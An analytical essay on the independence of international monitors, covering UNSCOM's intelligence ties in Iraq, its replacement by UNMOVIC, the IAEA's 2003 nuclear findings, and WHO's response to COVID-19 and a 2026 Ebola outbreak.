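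This brought Washington close to UNSCOM, and other governments noticed. Thomas Pickering, the American ambassador to the UN in 1991, used to go up to Ekeus's office during breaks in Council meetings to hear the latest. When other members asked why Pickering was so well informed, Ekeus answered that Pickering took the trouble to come, and that he could not visit every delegate himself. He did brief each month's Council president, partly so that the smaller members would not feel excluded. No rule favoured the Americans, but an ambassador whose country had no satellites and no inspectors on the team would have had much less to offer in return.

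UNSCOM also depended on the threat of force. In the summer of 1992 Iraq refused to let a team into the Ministry of Agriculture in Baghdad, where Ekeus believed it kept weapons documents, and the inspectors surrounded the building. Ekeus and the Council's president drafted a statement that warned of "serious consequences", but the American delegate had those words removed in a closed meeting. When Ekeus reached Baghdad, Tariq Aziz, one of Iraq's most senior officials, told him that Iraq knew every word spoken in the meeting and saw no reason to give way. Ekeus appealed to the White House. Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, had not heard about the deletion, but his assistant admitted ordering it. By the time Washington threatened to bomb the building, Ekeus had withdrawn the inspectors after Iraqis attacked them with knives. Iraq then let a team in, but it found no documents in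 the ministry.

Inspectors backed by one government's aircraft cannot easily stay independent of that government, but the inspectors in Iraq could not have done their work without those aircraft.

### The eavesdropping reports of 1999

In January 1999 American newspapers reported that intelligence had also passed from the inspectors to Washington. One of the most detailed accounts appeared in the Washington Post on 8 January, and Per Klevnas, in *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*, later posted a copy to a mailing list of campaigners against sanctions on Iraq. The Post, relying on American and UN officials, reported that Scott Ritter, a former US Marine who worked as an UNSCOM inspector, proposed in 1995 that inspectors carry radio scanners and recorders supplied by Israel, and that Ekeus approved the idea in 1996. The inspectors reportedly recorded the coded radio traffic of the units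 that hid Iraq's weapons, then took the recordings by hand to Britain, Israel and the United States for decoding. Some of the messages warned weapons sites that inspectors were on their way. These were decoded too late to help that day's search but showed how the concealment worked.

In March 1998 the United States took over the eavesdropping and replaced the portable scanners with automatic equipment that sent the signals by satellite to the US National Security Agency. American officials said that this protected inspectors, whom the Iraqis might otherwise have caught with a scanner, while Ritter said that Washington wanted full control. The Israelis had supplied complete transcripts, but the Americans supplied only extracts, and only to UNSCOM's head, by then the Australian diplomat Richard Butler, and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer. Washington kept the rest, including material that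 might help it to destabilize Saddam Hussein's government.

American officials first denied using the intelligence for their own purposes, then called it a bonus from legitimate work. That defence has some merit, because the forces that hid the weapons also guarded Saddam and used the same encrypted frequencies for both jobs. Anyone listening for information about the weapons would also hear about him, as Ekeus had explained to members of the Council early in 1997. This overlap explains how Washington got the extra material, but not why UNSCOM wasn't shown all of it. Ekeus had complained about this well before the American takeover. Barton Gellman, in *UNSCOM colluded with US*, quotes a September 1996 memo in which Ekeus told the head of the CIA that the commission had carried out three collection missions that year and had seen none of the data.

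The Washington Post published a more damaging report on 2 March 1999. In 1996, American technicians installed a relay for UNSCOM's monitoring cameras and hid antennas in it that picked up microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. According to the newspaper's sources, the operation had nothing to do with forbidden weapons and UNSCOM did not know about it. The White House and the State Department would not discuss the details. Secretary-General Kofi Annan, Butler and Ekeus all denied knowing about the operation.

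Butler had responded to the January reports by saying, "Have we facilitated spying? Are we spies? Absolutely not!" (RFE/RL, *Iraq*, 1999). He added that UNSCOM had accepted American help only for disarmament. That may well have been true, but it does not address Washington's purposes in giving the help. Annan's position was more awkward, because his advisers had told Gellman that he was convinced the United States had used the inspectors to penetrate Saddam's security. In public he said that there was no evidence, only rumours, and that the Security Council, not he, was responsible for supervising UNSCOM.

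Ekeus went further after he left UNSCOM. BBC News' *Iraq arms teams were 'manipulated'* (2002) reports him as saying that the Americans had sought information on Saddam's movements, which was outside UNSCOM's mandate, and that there had been attempts to provoke crises that could justify military action. He said that at other times Washington had pressed the inspectors to call off searches because it no longer wanted a confrontation, and that other Security Council members, including Russia, had also tried to influence the inspections. He maintained that none of this pressure on him had succeeded.

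Iraq had grounds for suspicion even if Ekeus and Butler were entirely honest. A government deciding whether to admit inspectors has to consider how others will use what the inspectors see and the equipment they install. According to newspaper reports summarized in Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, information from the eavesdropping helped the United States choose targets in Iraq in December 1998.

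### How access ended

The inspections stopped three weeks before the first spying reports appeared, so the reports did not end them. Tension over UNSCOM's American staff had already been growing. According to the commission's chronology, Iraq ordered the Americans to leave immediately in November 1997, and Butler temporarily withdrew most of the other staff. Iraq banned inspections on 5 August 1998 and also banned routine monitoring of known sites on 31 October. It backed down in November, when an American attack was imminent.

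In mid-December Butler reported that Iraq was still obstructing the searches. President Clinton prepared to bomb, and Butler withdrew his inspectors for their safety. The United States and Britain attacked with aircraft and missiles from 16 to 19 December, and Iraq refused to let the inspectors return. Many later accounts wrongly say that Iraq expelled them that month. FAIR, an American media watchdog, has catalogued newspaper reports that repeated the mistake even after it had been corrected.

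Iraq shut out the IAEA along with UNSCOM, although the Agency had a standing secretariat and nobody had accused its team of planting antennas. This suggests that loaned staff were not Iraq's main objection. Ekeus gave Scoblic and Rice another explanation in *Shifting Priorities*. He said that routine visits to known factories had caused little friction, and that the confrontations came when inspectors searched places Iraq had not declared. A government with something to hide would have resented those searches whoever paid the inspectors, and even one with nothing left to hide might have resented them if it feared that the inspectors' notes would be used to plan bombing.

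The reports did end UNSCOM itself, however. Russia was already demanding Butler's removal, and France wanted a system that did not rely on officials lent by governments. In February 1999 Butler announced that he would not seek another term.

### The redesign

Amorim's panel recommended inspections that would be, if anything, more intrusive, carried out by a body with "a clear United Nations identity". The UN Security Council followed much of this advice in *Resolution 1284 (1999)*, which replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) and gave it the same rights of access. The vote on 17 December was 11 to none, with China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstaining. In Ekeus's opinion, they abstained chiefly because they wanted clearer terms for lifting sanctions.

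Choosing a head took weeks. Annan nominated Ekeus, with strong American support. According to the Jamestown Foundation, Russian diplomats objected that Baghdad would not accept him, and they held his ties to UNSCOM against him. His supporters valued his close knowledge of Iraq's weapons, which seems to have been much of what Iraq and Russia disliked. The Council settled on Blix, who had run the IAEA when it missed Iraq's nuclear programme.

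Blix's plan for the new body, which the United Nations (2000) circulated that April, changed the terms on which people and information entered.

| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Mostly on loan from governments, which paid them | Mostly UN employees under Article 100, who take no instructions from any government |
| Unpaid loans of experts | Normal | Only in special circumstances, with the chairman's express approval |
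| Money | Donations and frozen Iraqi assets, later Iraqi oil revenue | Iraqi oil revenue |
| National intelligence | From governments, with some collection run jointly | From governments, through the chairman or one office, with nothing to go back |

UNMOVIC was to recruit from as many countries as possible and to train its inspectors in Iraqi customs and sensitivities as well as in weapons technology. Former UNSCOM staff could apply for posts but were not entitled to them. Two thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff, who had years of experience, had already left by then.

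The change in funding was smaller than it looks. In 1991 the Council had already made Iraq liable for the inspectors' costs, but Iraq would not acknowledge the debt, and at first there were no UN-controlled oil sales from which to collect it. By 1999 the proceeds of Iraq's oil sales went into a UN-controlled account. This is an unusual source of income for an international body, because neither Iraq nor the states accusing it could cut it off at will. Ekeus pointed out that UNSCOM had been funded with the same money in its last years and was identical to its successor in that respect.

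He also defended the use of loaned experts. He said they had signed the same obligations as other UN field staff, and that borrowing them gave the Council high quality without a permanent bureaucracy. He had a point about quality, but the obligations bound only the inspectors. A foreign ministry could still promote them, recall them or stop their pay.

The rule on intelligence, which dealt with the scanners that inspectors had carried from 1996, let governments tell UNMOVIC where to look but barred UNMOVIC from reporting back what it had seen. One official would receive the material, judge its reliability and pass it only to people the chairman named. The plan still allowed talks with the providers to clarify a tip or say what would be useful, and an alert intelligence officer can learn a good deal from the questions asked. A one-way rule also could not have stopped the hidden antennas, because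 UNSCOM had never agreed to send anything through them. Amorim's panel came closer to solving that problem when it recommended that the inspectors procure their monitoring technology independently.

It is hard to tell how far all this reassured Iraq. Baghdad kept UNMOVIC out for almost three years and relented only in the autumn of 2002, when the United States was openly preparing for war. The first inspectors arrived on 27 November under a new resolution, 1441, which strengthened their powers. In a speech on 6 January 2003, Saddam accused these inspectors too of intelligence work, citing their requests for lists of scientists and their questions about army camps. Iraq kept making the charge because it was useful, even though the new rules had taken away its best evidence.

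### What the IAEA found in early 2003

The IAEA, now led by Mohamed ElBaradei, an Egyptian lawyer, returned alongside UNMOVIC. Washington had claimed that Iraq had tried to buy uranium in Africa and was buying aluminium tubes for centrifuges, the fast-spinning cylinders that enrich uranium for reactors or bombs. ElBaradei reported on both claims to the Council on 7 March. His statement, *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, explains how his staff tested each.

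The uranium claim rested, as far as the Agency could see, on documents about a sale by Niger to Iraq between 1999 and 2001. Both governments denied the sale when inspectors asked, but their denials proved little. Iraq said that one of its officials had visited Niger in February 1999 and suggested that the visit had started the story. The inspectors then obtained genuine correspondence from several offices of Niger's government and compared its form, layout, contents and signatures with the alleged contract papers. They concluded that the papers were not authentic, and outside experts agreed. ElBaradei called these specific allegations unfounded and promised to pursue any other evidence.

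The aluminium tubes were harder to assess because Iraq really had tried to buy them. It had sought large quantities of high-strength tube, 81 millimetres across, in breach of sanctions. Iraq said they were for artillery rockets, but their precision raised suspicion because it seemed excessive for a cheap rocket. The IAEA brought in specialists in centrifuge manufacture, examined Iraqi designs, purchase records, committee minutes and samples, and interviewed the people involved.

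The paperwork was coherent. It showed that before 1987 Iraqi engineers had measured a few imported rockets and copied the dimensions, but the copies worked badly. The project stalled for long periods, and each committee that tried to rescue it changed the specifications. The specialists added that Iraq was highly unlikely to have managed the redesign needed to turn the tubes into centrifuges. ElBaradei concluded that the purchases were probably unrelated to centrifuges, but he did not close the investigation.

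ElBaradei concluded that three months of intrusive inspections, 218 of them at 141 sites, had produced "no evidence or plausible indication of the revival of a nuclear weapons programme". He acknowledged that Iraq probably had the expertise to make magnets suitable for centrifuges. He also acknowledged that Iraqi interviewees had long insisted on taping their interviews, and that the IAEA had only just obtained two in private. He said that any verification leaves some uncertainty, particularly in a country with Iraq's record.

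### Why Washington did not believe it

Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, replied at the same meeting. He recalled that in 1991 the IAEA had been days away from concluding that Iraq had no nuclear programme, and he urged caution about a similar conclusion now. He also said that experts in a European country where Iraq had shopped for tubes thought the tolerances were too fine for unguided rockets. On 16 March, four days before the invasion began, Vice-President Dick Cheney said on *Meet the Press* that ElBaradei was wrong and that the IAEA had consistently underestimated or missed what Saddam was doing.

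The record that Powell and Cheney cited was a fair reason for doubt. ElBaradei's finding was an all-clear, and how much suspicion weakens an all-clear depends on how likely the listener thinks the inspectors are to miss something. If an official in Washington started out 70 per cent sure that Iraq had revived its programme, and thought that inspectors would detect such a programme nine times in ten and wrongly report one 5 per cent of the time when none existed, a clean report should bring her down to about 20 per cent. If she remembered 1991 and thought they would detect it only three times in ten, she should still be 63 per cent sure. She could doubt the report this much without thinking ElBaradei biased, if she thought Iraq could fool him again.

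Powell and Cheney judged the inspectors' chances in 2003 by the failure of inspections in the 1980s, but did not say why the comparison still held after the reforms that failure had prompted. The earlier inspectors had visited declared sites on a timetable. By 2003, inspectors could go anywhere without notice, took air and water samples, and knew the people and factories of the old programme from years of dismantling it.

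The two specific findings also met different responses. American officials did not seriously defend the Niger documents after 7 March, though the British government stood by its own claim that Iraq had sought African uranium, which it said rested on other intelligence. Anyone with the documents and a few genuine letters could repeat the IAEA's comparison, so no one had to trust the agency to accept that the documents were forged. Assessing the tubes required expert judgement, and that dispute continued. American experts were themselves divided. The Energy Department's centrifuge specialists had taken much the same view of the tubes as the IAEA later did, but the CIA had taken the opposite view, in effect overruling them. In rejecting the IAEA's finding, the administration was therefore also choosing between its own advisers.

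A less charitable reading is that no finding would have mattered. In SIPRI's *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors proved to be a fatal mistake*, a former inspector recalls that many senior people in the Bush administration saw no value in the United Nations and made their distaste clear. Iraq's suspected chemical and biological weapons were also a large part of the American case, and Blix could not offer similar reassurance about them. He told the Council on 7 March that he needed months more. Even a sincere official might have set aside the IAEA's answer, because the administration argued after the September 2001 attacks that it could not wait for proof. If a 10 per cent chance of an Iraqi bomb was enough to justify war, the official in the example would still have favoured war at 20 per cent, even with full confidence in the inspectors.

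These explanations are difficult to separate from outside, but the 1999 staff rules are not relevant to any of them. Those rules addressed Iraq's complaint that the inspectors served a hostile government. Washington complained that the inspectors were too easy to deceive, which a permanent contract and an oath of independence do not address. The IAEA's best response was to show its methods, and it was most successful where others could check the result themselves.

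### After the invasion

UN News' *IAEA should return to Iraq as soon as possible, Security Council told* records ElBaradei's request that the IAEA go back to Iraq and finish its work. Washington instead sent its own team, the Iraq Survey Group, which had more than a thousand people and access to the whole country. Its first leader, David Kay, had led the IAEA team that Iraqi guards blocked in 1991, and its second, Duelfer, had been Butler's deputy. Neither man was inclined to trust Saddam. The group's final report, in 2004, concluded that he had ended the nuclear programme in 1991, and it found no sign of a concerted effort to restart it. It also concluded that the tubes were most likely for rockets, and it found no evidence that Iraq had sought uranium abroad after 1991. But it concluded that Saddam had wanted to recover the ability to make banned weapons once sanctions ended, so the case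 for continued monitoring had been sound.

ElBaradei's standing in Washington did not recover after he was proved right about Iraq. His second term was due to end in 2005, and the Bush administration tried to prevent a third. It said that heads of UN agencies should serve no more than two terms, a principle the main donor governments shared. The principle was genuine but not always applied, since Blix had served four terms. American officials were also angry about Iraq and, by then, about ElBaradei's handling of Iran. The Washington Post reported in December 2004 that they had been studying intercepts of his telephone calls for material to use against him. They could not find a rival candidate with enough support. In June 2005 the United States dropped its opposition, and the IAEA's board reappointed him without a vote.

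## The World Health Organization and COVID-19

In January 2020, a new coronavirus was spreading in the Chinese city of Wuhan, and the Chinese government held nearly all the data on it. The World Health Organization (WHO) was in a similar position to the IAEA's inspectors before 1991, who saw only the sites that Iraq declared. WHO told every government about the outbreak within a week and issued its formal alarm within a month. Most governments did little for nearly six weeks after that, and American officials later accused WHO of covering up for Beijing.

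### How WHO learns of an outbreak

WHO works under the International Health Regulations, a treaty that its member states rewrote in 2005 after China hid the early spread of SARS, a disease caused by a related virus. A government that detects a serious or unusual outbreak has 48 hours to assess it. It then has 24 hours to notify WHO if the outbreak meets at least two of four conditions: it seriously affects health, it is unusual or unexpected, there is a significant risk that it will spread internationally, and there is a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade.

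WHO also hears of outbreaks from doctors' networks, other governments and software that scans the news. Before acting on such a report, it must ask the affected government to verify it, and the government has 24 hours to give a first reply. If the government turns down WHO's offer of help and the danger is great enough, WHO may tell other governments what it knows. It may also speak publicly about an outbreak that is already public knowledge if people need an authoritative account. WHO doesn't need the affected government's consent to share information in these cases, but it does need permission to send investigators.

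The highest alert WHO can issue is a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), which does not oblige any government to act. The Director-General normally convenes an Emergency Committee of outside experts, which hears from the affected state and gives advice. The Director-General then decides alone. Under Article 12 of the International Health Regulations, if the affected state agrees that there is an emergency, the Director-General can declare one immediately and consult the committee only on what to recommend. No Director-General used this faster route until 2026.

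*COVID-19* (2021), by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, contains the fullest chronology of the outbreak. WHO's member states requested the review in May 2020, and the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, set up the panel, so it was not entirely separate from WHO. Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia, led it. The panel's 13 members included Zhong Nanshan, the doctor who had told Chinese television viewers that the virus was passing between people.

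### From 31 December to 11 March

WHO learned of the outbreak on 31 December 2019 by three routes, none of them a notification from the Chinese government. Wuhan's health commission had sent two urgent notices to hospitals the day before, and a Chinese business website published one of them. Taiwan's disease control agency saw the news and emailed WHO to ask for more information. A machine translation of the website's article reached WHO's headquarters through its news-scanning system. WHO's office in China found a public bulletin in which the Wuhan commission described 27 cases of unexplained pneumonia.

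WHO asked China for details on 1 January and received information about 44 cases on 3 January. It alerted all governments on 5 January. The Panel called this early work "rapid and assiduous".

The next two weeks were slower. The Wuhan Institute of Virology had sequenced almost the whole genome of the virus by 2 January, but the first sequence became public only on 11 January. Thailand confirmed the first case outside China on 13 January. A WHO team reached Wuhan only on 20 January, the same day that Chinese experts confirmed publicly that people were infecting one another.

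The Emergency Committee met on 22 and 23 January. Its chairman, Didier Houssin, said that half the members wanted to declare an emergency, as Down To Earth's *'Neither severity, source nor extent of virus' transmission completely known yet'* (2020) reported. Tedros announced that he would not declare one that day. The members disliked having to choose between a full alarm and none and, according to Pharmaceutical Technology, asked for "a more nuanced system". China locked down Wuhan on the second day of the meeting.

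Tedros then flew to Beijing and met President Xi Jinping. The committee reconvened on 30 January and recommended a declaration, which Tedros made the same day.

| Date in 2020 | What WHO did | Cases reported by then |
|---|---|---|
| 5 January | Alerted all governments | 44, all in Wuhan |
| 23 January | Declined to declare a PHEIC | 557 confirmed in China |
| 30 January | Declared a PHEIC | Over 20,000 confirmed or suspected in China; 98 in 18 other countries |
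| 11 March | Called the outbreak a pandemic | 118,000 in 114 countries |

The word "pandemic" then had no legal meaning in the Regulations. WHO used it because governments had not understood that a PHEIC was already the highest alert, and because WHO officials were alarmed by how little those governments were doing.

### The charge of favouring China

The American government repeated its criticisms of WHO when it left the organization. *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026), a statement from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, accuses WHO of declaring the emergency late and of echoing and praising China's response despite evidence that China had under-reported cases, suppressed information and been slow to confirm that the virus spread between people. American officials have at other times also criticized WHO's travel advice and its treatment of Taiwan. Some of these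 charges are stronger than others.

On 30 January 2020, the Emergency Committee's statement (WHO, 2020) welcomed the leadership of "the very highest levels of Chinese government" and their commitment to transparency. Tedros said the same day that China was setting a new standard for outbreak response. WHO also thanked China for sharing the genome "immediately", but this was untrue. An Associated Press investigation, carried in the Los Angeles Times as *China delayed releasing coronavirus information for days at start of outbreak* (2020), found that three government laboratories had decoded the genome more than a week before China released it. CBS News, which carried the same investigation, reported that officials released the genome only after another Chinese laboratory had published it without waiting for them.

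Like WHO, President Trump praised China, thanking it on Twitter on 24 January 2020 for its efforts and transparency. Readers discount a president's compliments as diplomacy, but when a health agency calls a government transparent, other health ministries may take it as a finding about the quality of that government's data.

The case against WHO itself over human-to-human transmission rests mainly on a message it posted on 14 January, which said that preliminary investigations by the Chinese authorities had found no clear evidence of such transmission. At a briefing the same day, WHO epidemiologist Maria Van Kerkhove told reporters that limited transmission, mainly within families, was possible. The Panel confirms that WHO advised governments of the possibility of transmission and recommended precautions for health workers. WHO therefore disclosed the danger, but the message that most people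 saw repeated a reassurance from a government with a motive to play the outbreak down, and it left out WHO's own doubts. The Panel thought WHO should have told countries to assume that a new respiratory virus spreads between people until the evidence shows otherwise.

WHO's travel advice suited Beijing, which wanted other countries to keep their borders open. On 30 January the committee recommended no travel restrictions, and the next day the United States barred most foreigners who had recently been in China. One test for favouritism is whether WHO gives similar advice when the affected country is poor and weak. In May 2026, during an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, it gave much the same advice in stronger words, telling governments in *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) that border closures and travel restrictions have "no basis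 in science". WHO also opposed a travel ban during the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014, as did the Obama administration, according to the American doctor Gounder.

WHO treated China like any other country in its travel advice. This was impartial, but the advice may still have been bad. People with COVID-19 are often infectious before they fall ill, which is rare with Ebola, and several of the countries that contained the virus best closed their borders early. During SARS, under the older rules, WHO advised travellers to avoid Hong Kong and parts of mainland China, as well as Toronto. Member states then wrote into the 2005 Regulations a duty to avoid unnecessary interference with travel and trade.

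Taiwan is the most awkward case for WHO. Beijing claims the island as part of China, and WHO's member states do not recognize it as a separate member. Taiwan attended their annual assembly as an observer from 2009 to 2016, while its relations with Beijing were fairly good. The invitations stopped after Taiwanese voters elected a president whom Beijing distrusted. WHO's lawyers said that a Director-General could invite Taiwan only with clear support from the members, which no longer existed. No health criterion had changed, so the reason was political, but it came from the member states more than from WHO's staff. Bruce Aylward, a senior WHO official, made matters worse in March 2020. When a Hong Kong journalist asked him about Taiwan's membership in a video interview, he said he couldn't hear her, and the call soon ended.

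Taiwan's government says it warned WHO about human-to-human transmission on 31 December 2019. In its email, published in April 2020, the government mentioned atypical pneumonia and said the patients were in isolation, but did not mention transmission between people. Taiwanese officials argued that any doctor would have understood what isolation implied. That may be true, but the government was asking for information about Chinese news reports that WHO was already receiving by other routes. Taiwan's exclusion from WHO does not seem to have delayed the first alert, though it gave Taiwan good reason to doubt that WHO would treat it fairly.

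### Bias or dependence

WHO could have gone easy on China because its officials favoured Beijing, or because they needed data that only Beijing could supply. Biased officials would probably have been as content with China in private as they were in public, whereas officials who needed the data would probably have complained privately and also gone easy on other governments that controlled information they needed.

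Recordings of WHO's internal meetings in January 2020, obtained by the Associated Press, suggest that WHO depended on China for information. Officials complained that China was not giving them enough detail to assess how the virus spread. Michael Ryan, WHO's head of emergencies, told colleagues that this would not have happened in Congo. According to the version of the investigation in The Commercial Dispatch, China delayed supplying detailed data on patients and cases for at least two weeks after the genome came out. The recordings also suggest that officials praised China in public to coax more information out of it.

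WHO has deferred to weaker governments as well. In 2014 it took almost five months to declare an emergency over Ebola in West Africa. The following year, the Associated Press published internal emails in which officials worried that a declaration would anger the affected countries and damage their economies. WHO showed this deference even though no one has suggested that Guinea, one of those countries, had captured it. Financial contributions do not explain WHO's deference to China either, since the United States gave far more.

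Dependence did not force WHO to stay silent, however. During SARS the Director-General, Gro Harlem Brundtland, publicly criticized China for not letting WHO help sooner, and China became more open. Tedros also had more freedom than he used in January 2020, because the committee only advises. In July 2022 he declared an emergency over mpox, a viral disease related to smallpox, although nine members of his committee opposed it and six supported it. He may have learned from COVID-19, or he may have found it easier to act when no single powerful government stood to lose.

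Whether WHO's staff were biased or dependent on Beijing's data, a rival government would have had reason to complain, because what WHO said about China depended partly on keeping China's goodwill. Bias would call for new staff or stricter rules. If the problem was dependence, new staff would need Beijing's data just as much and might well behave the same way. To reduce that dependence, WHO would need a right of access or a source of information that the affected state does not control.

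### China's objections

Beijing complained about the reviews too. When Australia called for an independent inquiry in April 2020, Chinese officials treated it as an American-inspired attempt to blame China. A month later China joined more than a hundred countries in supporting the resolution that led to the Panel, though Xi wanted the review to wait until the pandemic was under control. The Panel said in an interim report in January 2021 that Chinese authorities could have acted more forcefully in January 2020. China's foreign ministry answered that China had taken decisive measures on incomplete information and won time for other countries.

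The dispute over the origin of the virus was worse. In March 2021 a WHO-convened team of Chinese and international scientists called a laboratory accident extremely unlikely. Tedros publicly disagreed on the day the report came out, saying that the team had struggled to obtain raw data and that the laboratory question needed more investigation. American officials still cite the finding as a whitewash and rarely mention his objection. In July Tedros proposed audits of laboratories in Wuhan, and Zeng Yixin, a Chinese deputy health minister, rejected the plan as disrespectful to common sense and arrogant towards science.

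Chinese officials argued that they had shown the visiting experts the data, that privacy law prevented them from handing over patients' records, and that WHO should also look for the origin in other countries. The last argument has some merit, because an impartial investigation applies the same tests everywhere. The Panel noted some evidence that the virus might have been circulating outside China late in 2019, although it warned that contaminated samples might explain it. But the earliest known cases were in Wuhan, so an investigation that treated every country the same way would still have started there.

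When WHO praised China in January 2020, its staff feared that they would lose access if they criticized the country. The quarrel showed that this fear was reasonable, even if praise was a poor way of dealing with it. After Tedros criticized China in 2021, China refused the next stage of the investigation.

### What the Panel found

The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response thought the outbreak had probably met the criteria for a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) by 22 January 2020, eight days before WHO Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared one. It attributed the delay to the International Health Regulations, which it considered too cautious, rather than to favouritism. Under the Regulations, officials must verify each report confidentially, step by step, while news of an outbreak spreads online within hours. In the Panel's view, the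 system was biased towards inaction and should instead favour action when a new respiratory disease appears.

It also found that WHO lacked powers that people thought it had. Member states had been reluctant to let it investigate outbreaks and report on them immediately, and its teams often had to negotiate at length before a government let them in. The Director-General formally held many of the necessary powers but had difficulty using them. Precarious funding added to the problem. Health officials at every level saw only disadvantages in drawing attention to an outbreak.

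The Panel proposed that WHO should be able to publish information about dangerous outbreaks without a government's approval and visit the sites at short notice. WHO experts would hold standing visas so that governments could not delay their entry. The Director-General would declare emergencies using clear, published criteria and tell governments the same day what to do.

The Panel was most critical of national governments. On 30 January the Emergency Committee had said that countries could still interrupt the spread if they found cases early, isolated and treated them, traced contacts and promoted social distancing. Only a minority of governments took comprehensive action, and the Panel called February 2020 "a lost month".

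### Would more trust have helped?

The order of events suggests that governments ignored the alarm for reasons other than distrust of WHO, so the episode is weaker evidence for the argument about impartiality. Washington's quarrel with WHO became serious in April, after the lost month. Governments in western Europe, which trusted WHO and later defended it against Trump, also waited. Italy, Spain, France and Britain ordered national lockdowns only between 9 and 23 March.

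Taiwan, by contrast, had strong reason to distrust both WHO and Beijing. On 31 December its officials began boarding flights from Wuhan to check passengers, as one would expect of a government that suspected concealment. Anyone who thought WHO was shielding China also had no reason to doubt its emergency declaration of 30 January, since that bias would have led WHO to understate the danger.

The Panel concluded that governments did not act because they did not appreciate the threat or know how to respond, and because "wait and see" seemed less burdensome than acting. It observed that memories of SARS had prepared several Asian countries, and that countries that had fought Ebola drew on that experience. The Panel studied 28 countries but did not measure their trust in WHO, so it cannot rule out that distrust mattered in some of them.

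WHO's past alerts probably made waiting look reasonable. It had declared five PHEICs before COVID-19, for influenza in 2009, polio and Ebola in 2014, Zika in 2016 and Ebola again in 2019. Only the influenza had reached nearly every country, and it had proved milder than many people feared. A European health minister who fully trusted WHO might have put the chance of a disaster at home at one in five or less. That chance would hardly have justified closing schools and businesses, but it would easily have justified buying masks and preparing tests, which many governments did not do in time.

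Distrust therefore explains little of the lost month, though it could have mattered if governments had been ready to act. The delay that the United States complained about was also comparatively short. Tedros might have declared the emergency eight days earlier, but 41 days passed between his declaration and the WHO calling the outbreak a pandemic. An earlier declaration would have helped only if governments had responded to it better than they did to the later one.

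### The American exit and the amended Regulations

On 14 April 2020 President Trump halted American funding for WHO while his officials reviewed its conduct. In May he wrote to Tedros threatening to make the halt permanent unless WHO showed its independence from China within 30 days. The letter cited December 2019 reports in the medical journal *The Lancet*, which said it had never published them. Trump announced the end of the relationship 11 days later and gave formal notice of withdrawal in July. Joe Biden cancelled the withdrawal on his first day as president in January 2021, before it took effect.

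Trump restarted the withdrawal on his first day back in office in January 2025, and his government declared it complete on 22 January 2026. The Department of Health and Human Services says the United States had recently been paying about $111 million a year in mandatory dues and another $570 million in voluntary contributions. The United States has stopped both and recalled its staff. The Associated Press' *US completes withdrawal from World Health Organization* (2026) reported that, according to the WHO, the country still owed more than $130 million.

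In a joint statement that HHS published, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. accused WHO of following an agenda set by nations hostile to American interests. They also complained that WHO had not approved the withdrawal and would not hand over the American flag from its headquarters. Lawrence Gostin (2026), a health lawyer who directs a centre that collaborates with WHO, reports that in May of that year the member states still described the United States as a member. They warned that it would lose its vote if it did not pay its dues by 2027.

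When the United States left WHO, the organization lost the member that paid the most and pressed hardest for reform, and it became no less dependent on China. The United States may also have lost some warnings. American officials admitted to the Associated Press that they had not settled how to replace data from other countries that could give early notice of a new pandemic.

WHO's members amended the Regulations in June 2024. The amendments added a level above a PHEIC, the "pandemic emergency", for a disease that is spreading widely, or is likely to, and threatens to overwhelm health systems. The amendments took effect in September 2025 for the countries that accepted them. The members also adopted a separate Pandemic Agreement in 2025 but were still negotiating its rules on sharing virus samples a year later (UN News, 2026).

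The amendments gave WHO a higher alarm than a PHEIC, which critics had complained it lacked. They did not give WHO the right, proposed by the Panel, to visit outbreak sites or publish information without first consulting the government concerned. In 2022 the Biden administration had proposed dropping the requirement that WHO consult the affected state before acting on outside reports, but other governments did not agree.

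Rubio and Kennedy rejected the amendments in July 2025. Kennedy wrongly said that the amendments would let WHO order lockdowns; the text defines WHO's recommendations as non-binding advice. The two men had a stronger argument when they said that the amendments did too little about political influence on WHO, particularly from China. But WHO can hardly become less dependent on an affected government without gaining more authority over it, which they also opposed.

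### The Ebola alert of 2026

On 5 May 2026 WHO issued an alert about an outbreak in Ituri, a province in the war-torn east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Health workers were among the dead. The cause was Bundibugyo virus, a rare type of Ebola that standard field tests often miss. According to The Intercept's *Trump Administration Tries to Shift Blame for Ebola Response* (2026), a laboratory in the capital analysed samples on 14 May and confirmed the virus the next day.

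Tedros declared a PHEIC on 17 May, when there were eight confirmed and 246 suspected cases in Ituri and two confirmed cases in Uganda's capital. He did not wait for a committee, which WHO (2026) described as a first. He could act without one because Congo and Uganda agreed, and he thanked both governments for their frankness. In January 2020 he could have done the same only if China had consented.

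Rubio told reporters two days later that WHO had been "a little late" to identify the outbreak, though he also named WHO and the CDC as the leads in the response (Jamaica Observer, 2026). An unnamed State Department official was harsher, complaining that WHO took ten days to confirm the outbreak and linking the delay to an alleged cover-up of COVID-19 for the Chinese Communist Party (News Times, 2026). A department spokesman later told The Intercept that WHO had not informed the world of its concerns until 15 May.

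The spokesman's claim does not fit the alert of 5 May. There was a ten-day gap, but the Regulations make the affected state responsible for confirming and reporting an outbreak, as WHO's regional officials told The Intercept. Tedros suggested that Rubio might not understand how the Regulations work, according to LBCI's *WHO says US criticism of Ebola response may be due to* (2026). WHO might still have pressed Congo to move the samples faster. Margaret Harris, a former WHO official, blamed the fragile health system instead, and pointed out that American aid had once supported health workers in such places.

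The US government's actions differed from its statements. On 18 May, a day after WHO advised all countries against travel restrictions, the CDC barred most foreigners who had been in Congo, Uganda or South Sudan in the previous 21 days. The exemptions at first included permanent residents (Immigration Policy Tracking Project, *CDC order under Title 42 imposes entry restrictions on certain noncitizens*, 2026), but on 22 May the CDC announced that the government could bar them too (*Statement*, 2026). By June American officials were urging Europe to restrict travel as well.

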